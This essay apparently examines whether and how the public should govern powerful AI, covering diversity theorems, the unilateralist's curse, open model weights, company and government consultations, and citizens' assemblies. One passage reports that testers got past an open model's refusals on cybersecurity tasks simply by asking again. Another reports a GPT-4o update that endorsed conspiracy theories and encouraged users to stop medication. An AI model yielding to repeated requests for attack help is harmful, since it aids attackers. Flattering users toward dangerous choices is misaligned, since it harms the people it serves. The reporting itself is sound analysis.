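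The proof depends on having copies of the same solver. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six. If someone throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the best fifty solvers, all fifty will almost certainly be copies of the same one. An employer choosing among real applicants would never have to choose between a varied group and fifty copies of one person, so the theorem can't guide hiring, though Page had used it that way.

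Hong and Page also ran a simulation that did not rely on copies. Solvers searched for high values among 2,000 positions arranged in a circle, and each solver could make jumps of three particular lengths. In one version, random teams of ten scored 94.53 and teams of the ten best solvers scored 92.56. Thompson repeated the experiment with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that randomness rather than diversity explained the result.

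Singer (2019) disagrees with her, arguing in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that her conclusion depends on how one measures diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* defends the theorem against her but accepts that her point about random selection matters.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) offers a more useful explanation. Only twelve jump lengths were possible, and nearly half of the random teams had all twelve among their members, so those teams could search exhaustively. The values around the circle were also random, so there was no pattern for an expert to exploit. When Reijula and Kuorikoski added a pattern, the best individuals won if the team was small and the problem simple, but random teams had a slight advantage when the team was larger and the problem more complex.

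All these models also assume that everyone agrees which of two positions is better, an assumption that often fails in politics. In the original model, the random team always ends up unanimous and correct, which is rare in parliaments. Even without the theorem, people with different experience could plausibly find solutions that similar experts miss, but this does not show that everyone should take part. Landemore herself says diversity can help a group of three, so a small, varied committee might capture much of the benefit. She has since proposed assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

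### Voters who are wrong in the same direction

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2007 book that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, for example by underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. Such mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose 10% of voters know the right answer and the other 90% guess. If the guesses split evenly, the right answer gets 55% of the vote. If 60% of the guessers choose the wrong answer, the right one gets 46% and loses.

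Voters also have little reason to correct their mistakes. If better policies would be worth $10,000 to someone, but their vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, studying the issues is worth a tenth of a cent to them. The philosopher Jason Brennan sorts most voters into "hobbits", who know little about politics, and "hooligans", who follow it like sports fans. He favours some form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which might mean a test for voters or, as Mill proposed, extra votes for those who know more.

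One expert can be more accurate than a group. If an expert is right 80% of the time, adding two people who are each right 60% of the time and taking a majority vote reduces accuracy to 74%. A group of people who are each right 60% of the time needs 17 independent members to match the expert.

Landemore accepts that a majority amplifies any bias most of its members share. But she thinks this produces disastrous decisions only if voters are both inaccurate and alike in their thinking, which she considers unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent. Her view is too optimistic as a general rule. American voters gave presidents no detectable credit for disaster preparedness that saved many times its cost, and a free press did not correct that.

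Another reply is that experts are no better than voters. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2023) argue in *Analytical Democratic Theory* that the case against voters relies on outdated and mistaken psychology. In *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023), published on Crooked Timber, they add that experts, including Caplan, Brennan and themselves, can be at least as eager as ordinary citizens to seize on convenient facts. A response on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the three still accept that voter ignorance is a serious problem and that errors cancelling out will often fail to solve it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether reform can reduce voters' errors more safely than excluding people can.

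Excluding people for incompetence requires someone to decide who is competent. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable dispute. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. For decisions about AI, a test of technical knowledge would favour people who work in the industry. They share training, employers and often a financial interest in the answer, so 17 of them may provide far fewer than 17 independent opinions.

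### What only the affected people know

Some people know things that neither experts nor most voters do. Siddarth argues that no centre of power can gather all the information it needs, and gives an example from India, where the law restricts prenatal testing because some parents abort girls. Siddarth says that language models now make it easy to get around these restrictions, and that the people who build and test the models have not noticed. Siddarth gives no figures, but a safety team in San Francisco would have little reason to look for this harm unless someone who knew India told them about it.

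A majority vote can waste knowledge that only a few voters have. If only 5% of voters have seen a harm, the other 95% can outvote them. Discussion before the vote can spread what those few know to everyone else. This makes voters' errors less independent, but it also makes each voter better informed.

People with local knowledge may therefore need to be heard more than they need a majority of votes. But decision-makers have to take what they say seriously, and officials in Java could usually ignore villagers who complained about theft from road projects. Giving people a share in the decision, such as a vote, gives decision-makers more reason to listen.

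### When one person's mistake is enough

These arguments concern people who make one decision together. Capability access lets each person act alone, so the number of separate decisions grows with the number of people. Suppose 100 actors could each take a step that would harm everyone, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

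1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

where *N* is the number of actors and *p* is each one's chance of making the mistake. If a majority had to agree, the chance would be close to zero.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and describes it as the reverse side of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average judgement tends to become more accurate, but its most optimistic judgement moves further above the truth.

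The curse can be strong in small groups too. In one of their examples, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. With five such actors, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 58%, but a majority vote would approve the project only 3% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. American microbiologists did better in 1974 by pausing research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

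A vote limited to those with the means to carry out a project will favour going ahead, because people who think the project is a bad idea may never acquire those means. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this bias. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite bias. If each of 100 actors independently had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful step, they would block it about 63% of the time.

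Voting also protects people only to the extent that voters' errors are independent. If all 100 actors relied on the same safety test, and it failed 1% of the time, they would all be wrong in the same 1% of cases, and a majority vote would be no safer than letting each of them decide alone.

### Doubts about the curse

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may seem to favour people who acted alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites this admission to argue that society should not discourage such acts. Bostrom and colleagues, however, say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that excessive deference to authority in the past may have offset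 the curse.

Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse does not affect every group of agents. Someone who knows that others have declined to act can treat this as evidence against acting and demand a larger expected benefit before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the required benefit nearly doubles when the number of actors rises from two to four. This adjustment helps only if people know roughly how many others face the same choice and also care about the result, so it would not stop a criminal.

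### The case for open model weights

One developer can publish the weights of a powerful model even if every other developer thinks the model is too dangerous to release. Anyone who downloads the weights can then decide alone to use the model in ways that most people would forbid.

The strongest argument for publishing a model's weights is that it stops a few companies or governments from being the only ones with powerful AI, which they could use against everyone else, even to stage a coup. But weights are of little use without computers to run them, and a government that can run a million copies of a model has little to fear from citizens who can run one each. Open weights therefore limit concentrated power less than they seem to, though they can stop a company from cutting off its users or charging whatever it likes.

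Open models also allow independent scrutiny, because a researcher with the weights can examine how a model works without its developer's permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open models in some of its safety research. However, this scrutiny covers only the models that developers choose to publish, and they may keep their strongest models private.

Poorer countries may gain the most from open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says users can adapt an open model to their own tasks and keep their data private, and that nobody can withdraw it. Being able to adapt a model would be valuable in India, where Siddarth says many models work badly. Open models can also be far cheaper. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices,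 compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5.

### How attackers use them

Low prices and privacy help criminals too. AISI tested open models on 70 cybersecurity tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The best, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

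The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have caught up with those two between August and November, though AISI warned that its results could not predict this.

Official reports from that autumn show attackers using open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 1,831 reports of cyberattacks over the year, 80 of them nationally significant, in an annual review that techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* dates to 3 November. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers had been adapting and retraining open models for their intelligence needs instead of building their own.

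Later that month, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reported that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Earlier in the year, Lawfare reported that open models were helping expert hackers work faster but could not yet run a whole campaign on request.

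This is good evidence that attackers find open models useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without them. The NCSC did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, and the resale shows that some criminals can get access to models even when the weights are private. The attackers also exploited known weaknesses that ordinary security measures could often have fixed. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

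A developer can ban a user of a closed model or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights. Losing that control matters less for a model that helps with hacking, because defenders can repair a flaw after an attack, than it would for one that helped someone make a deadly virus. Open release therefore makes more sense for models that outsiders have tested and found to lack such abilities.

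### Why votes are not a precedent

Governments treated many groups better once those groups gained some power through the vote, but this is weak evidence for giving everyone powerful AI, because a vote is only a small share of a joint decision. If one voter in a million wants to cause a disaster, the other 999,999 can outvote them, and voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election. But if ten million people each have a tool that can cause a disaster, and one in a million of them wants to cause one, ten people can act without anyone else's agreement. Adding more voters doesn't stop those ten unless voters can also control access to the tool.

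Limiting control of the tool to a few people also risks mistakes. Suppose one company controls it and makes 100 important decisions about its use, each with an independent 1% chance of a disastrous mistake. The chance of at least one disaster is again 63%. This figure excludes deliberate abuse, which outsiders might be unable to stop. The company could also err by withholding the tool from people who need it, such as those defending a hospital's computers.

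If five people had to approve each decision by majority vote, and each had an independent 1% chance of error, the risk of at least one disaster in 100 decisions would fall to about 0.1%. The risk would be much higher if the five were executives reading the same test results, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Including outside experts with their own evidence, and people who know how the tool is affecting their communities, would make the errors more independent. These people could vote on the tool's use without each having a copy.

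## Public input into AI so far

Companies and governments have asked tens of thousands of people what they want from AI, but no group of ordinary citizens yet has a binding vote on how a leading company builds or uses its models.

### Who decides now

Company leaders make most of the decisions, including how a model should behave and when to release it, and they can change the rules later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) points out that the same company trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and decides who may use it. Unhappy users can move to a competitor, but they can't bring the months of conversations that made the system useful to them.

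The US administration has mostly relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, set up a team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. The accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes this as telling companies to police themselves.

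Earlier in 2026, the administration also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours, as Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts.

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers models on the European market, and its research exemption may exclude models that companies are still testing.

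Most of the world's people own no shares in these companies and can't vote in American or European elections.

### What companies have asked the public

Anthropic ran one of the best-known exercises, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles, and it wanted to see what would happen if the public supplied the principles. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, voted online on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could also add their own statements, and they cast about 38,000 votes.

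Software sorted the participants into groups that had voted alike, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. A statement supported by 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 80% support overall, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. A statement supported by 65% of each group has less support overall, but it scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. This method protects minorities, but it tends to drop the questions on which people disagree. For example, the final list left out rival statements about whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first.

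Anthropic then trained a model on the public's principles. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. However, Anthropic kept control of the constitution it used in its products. In 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it published a new constitution, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

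OpenAI began with its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which chose ten outside teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to prototype a method for gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that OpenAI never followed it with anything on the scale its reach would allow.

In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions. The company compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, and drafted changes where the two differed. Participants mostly agreed with the rulebook. OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. The public therefore had some influence on rules for real products, but the company chose the questions and had the final say on every change.

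Meta has held larger discussions. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality service. Two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants. Landemore thinks these forums proved that public deliberation can work at scale, but she calls them one-off pilots that measured sentiment.

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys of about 1,000 people each, from some 70 countries. One project on relationships between people and AI found that views differed widely between countries and that religious people were much more opposed. Siddarth, who heads the organisation, thinks such findings help show where countries need different rules. But Siddarth says public input does little to limit power, because participants usually have no leverage and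 everyone who has used the results has done so voluntarily.

In April 2025, users got OpenAI to withdraw a model update within about a week, without any formal consultation. After the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, people posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), the company noticed the problem because so many people complained about it publicly. Unlike survey participants, these users could embarrass the company in public and switch to a competitor.

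Social media is a poor way to find AI faults that are less entertaining or affect few people. Dai and colleagues therefore propose permanent systems to collect individual reports and look for patterns, as the United States does for vaccine side effects. Their effectiveness would depend largely on who ran them. A company could ignore reports about its own chatbot, but a hospital that collected reports about a note-taking system could stop buying it.

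### Three governments ask for comments

Governments can turn public comments into law, but they often do little with them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three consultations:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Open model weights | National plan for adopting AI |
| Open for comment | June to August 2023 | February to March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
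| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |

Anyone could respond, so the participants chose themselves. In the United States, about one person in a million responded. American officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened. It did not link to the plan in the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

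The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had carefully analysed the comments and used them to improve the plan. But it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and no indication of what had changed. The American report did not show how comments had influenced it either. It recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, in line with the many anonymous comments favouring open models, but officials may have reached that view without them.

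Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia. Its government also held public meetings, published a summary of the comments, and explained how people's concerns had led it to set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards. The group worked until September 2024. The result was modest, but people could see what the government had done with their comments.

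### Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts

Taiwan has gone furthest in turning public deliberation about AI into law. In 2024, scammers were using AI to make adverts in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what it should do. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked a representative group of 447. They met online in groups of about ten, and an idea could advance only if its author persuaded the rest of the group.

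An AI system combined the proposals from 44 groups on the same day. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's website, the assembly wanted platforms to label unsigned adverts as probable scams and to compensate people for losses from unsolicited deepfake adverts. It also wanted the government to slow down services that refused to comply. Tang reports that 85% of participants agreed with the package and the rest said they could live with it. The legislature then passed a law with support from several parties, and adverts impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

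These results come from the minister who ran the assembly. The figure is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot separate the law's effect from the platforms' own efforts or from scammers switching to other methods. Legislators might have acted without the assembly, since scams are unpopular with voters. Like famine, scam adverts have visible victims who can vote and a fairly clear remedy, which is less true of most AI risks. Still, the assembly produced specific rules that platforms had to follow, which none of the companies' exercises did.

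Tang says the digital ministry now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk, and that these assemblies include people harmed by the systems in question. A record of these assemblies would be more informative than one success, especially if it included cases where officials had wanted something different from what the assembly wanted.

### How much power changed hands

On a simplified version of the Democracy Levels scale by Ovadya and colleagues, the exercises rank as follows:

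| Who has the power | Examples |
|---|---|
| The organisation decides alone | Most decisions about training and release |
| The public advises and the organisation decides | Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's 2025 project, Meta's forums, the three government consultations, Taiwan's assembly |
| The public decides and the organisation must comply | None of these exercises |
| The public also chooses the questions and the procedure | None of these exercises |

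OpenAI's grants funded methods that could work at any level. Global Dialogues supplies advice that companies and governments can ignore. Taiwan's assembly had more effect than the others, but legislators could still have rejected its proposals.

Citizens' assemblies on subjects other than AI also usually advise rather than decide. Brussels regularly brings together 45 residents and 15 members of its regional parliament to work on subjects such as waste. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) notes that elected politicians decide whether to adopt such assemblies' proposals. Most of the organisers interviewed thought this was right, and many believed that people who feel heard are less likely to vote for extremist parties. But people can feel heard without changing decisions much, as in the Indonesian villages where a vote made people happier with much the same projects.

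An advisory board can have real influence if it advises a body with power over the people concerned. In 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue under safeguards, which the city council made law the next year. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits the clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies to Cambridge, although having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped. Harvard could not ignore the city where it wanted to build, but an AI company can train a model in one place and sell it almost everywhere.

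### Voting on each stage of development

Most public input exercises have asked people how a finished model should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should have a say much earlier, beginning with whether to build an AI system for a given purpose at all. Later decisions include what data to collect, how to label it, which type of model to build and what to train the model to achieve. Most people could not choose a model's architecture themselves, but they may care how much energy it uses or whether anyone can explain its decisions. Campaign groups with the right expertise could represent them.

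Bachmann and colleagues treat each of these decisions as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. Selecting several sources of data, for example, resembles electing a committee. They also treat the finished AI system as a kind of voting rule that turns people's preferences into a result. Researchers could then test whether the system meets standard requirements for a fair rule. One such requirement is that the system should not become less likely to give an answer if more people come to favour it and nobody turns against it.

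One difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each group. Suppose a hospital asks 900 patients and 100 nurses whether a chatbot should answer medical questions itself or refer them to staff, and 55% of patients and 10% of nurses want it to answer. Support for answering is 50.5% if every person counts equally and 32.5% if each group gets half the weight. Patients have more at stake, but nurses may know more about the chatbot's mistakes, and no formula can settle which matters more.

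Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Someone would then have to choose the council's members, and a vote to choose them would need its own weights. In practice, some existing authority has to start the process, so the people it leaves out may have no way to object later.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed within hours. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies still can't slow down, because each fears its rivals won't, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world and is independent of AI companies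 and national governments.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose six companies would each gain 10 from slowing down together. A company that races gets 6 whatever the others do, while one that slows down gets nothing if anyone else races. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the chance that all five rivals will do the same is above 60%. If each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is

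0.9⁵ = 59%

so the company races, even though everyone would prefer to slow down. If each rival were 95% likely to slow down, the chance would be 77% and the company would slow down too. A small increase in trust could therefore change the result without anyone forcing the companies to cooperate.

Landemore and Tang say this trust needs a way to check what companies are doing and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators can do some of the checking, but when AI companies hire them and set the risk thresholds, a rival government has little reason to trust the findings. An assembly with no stake in the race might be more believable. But its members would still rely on experts to tell them what was happening in data centres, and they could not honestly vouch for a training run they weren't allowed to see.

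The argument also assumes that everyone would rather slow down together than win. A company or government that valued racing ahead while the others slowed down at 12 would race even if it were certain the others would cooperate. Amodei himself says American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Trump dismissed the warnings behind Amodei's appeal as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry criticised "vicious competition". Either government could probably ignore the assembly with few immediate consequences beyond some loss of trust.

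Landemore's earlier plan for a global AI constitution has the same weakness. She proposes a mass consultation through chatbots, then online discussions between people, and finally national assemblies and a global one. No court could enforce the result. Landemore expects it to gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, and suggests that anyone who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to preferential deals for computer chips. But other governments and companies would have to impose those penalties. The United States, which already restricts China's access to advanced chips, has more power to do so than any assembly would.

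An assembly would also be slow. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking an assembly to set limits for officials before an emergency and to judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Officials would still need a reason to respect those limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have paid too much attention to randomly chosen groups that meet for a limited time, and should study lasting democratic publics instead. If a politician breaks a promise years later, a party or union can still punish them, but an assembly may have disbanded by then.

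### A council with contracts behind it

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a US council made up of a representative group of 100 randomly selected people. They would train for three months, serve for two years, and choose three constitutions for AI models. A company could sell a model to the federal government only if the model followed one of these constitutions, so ignoring the council would lose the company money.

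AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit constitutions, as could any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the submissions and test how models trained on them behaved. It could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

Companies could opt out by giving up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks large businesses and charities would come to prefer models that met the same standard. But a company could train one model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else. It could also submit its own constitution and, if the council chose it, change nothing. Companies would probably pick the least demanding of the three constitutions, so the council's influence would depend mainly on how demanding that one was.

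People outside the council would also shape its choices. Experts from government and industry would write its training materials, and companies could submit many of the options, much as village leaders in Indonesia may have influenced which projects reached a vote. A council of 100 people could also leave out small minorities by chance. If members were drawn purely at random, a minority making up 1% of the population would have no member on 37% of councils (0.99¹⁰⁰).

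The federal government could ignore the council most easily. If the president created the purchasing rule by executive order, the next president could cancel it. An act of Congress would be harder to repeal, and officials who broke it might face a lawsuit. Even then, the council would decide how models sold to the government should behave, but not how fast companies develop them or who else can use them.

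### Votes for people in other countries

Frazier's council would give people outside the United States no seats, even though they would use many of the models it influenced. A worldwide lottery would give them most of the seats. Of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Nearly four fifths would come from outside the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. That would be fair if everyone's interests count equally, but it would give their governments a reason to reject the assembly's decisions.

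Consulting people through chatbots would be quicker, but it would leave out anyone who does not use them. The models could also distort what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. She suggests reporting results by region, so that an average does not hide disagreements over issues such as data privacy and economic development.

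Smaller countries already have some voice through their governments. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants to add community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to such talks. This would include people whose governments represent them poorly, but the talks have no power over AI companies.

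One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes combining a global assembly with public ownership of shares in powerful AI companies. Shares would give the public power that advice does not, because a majority of a company's votes is normally enough to replace its directors. But someone would first have to buy the shares or force their owners to give them up. If one country's government held them, people in other countries would still have no vote.
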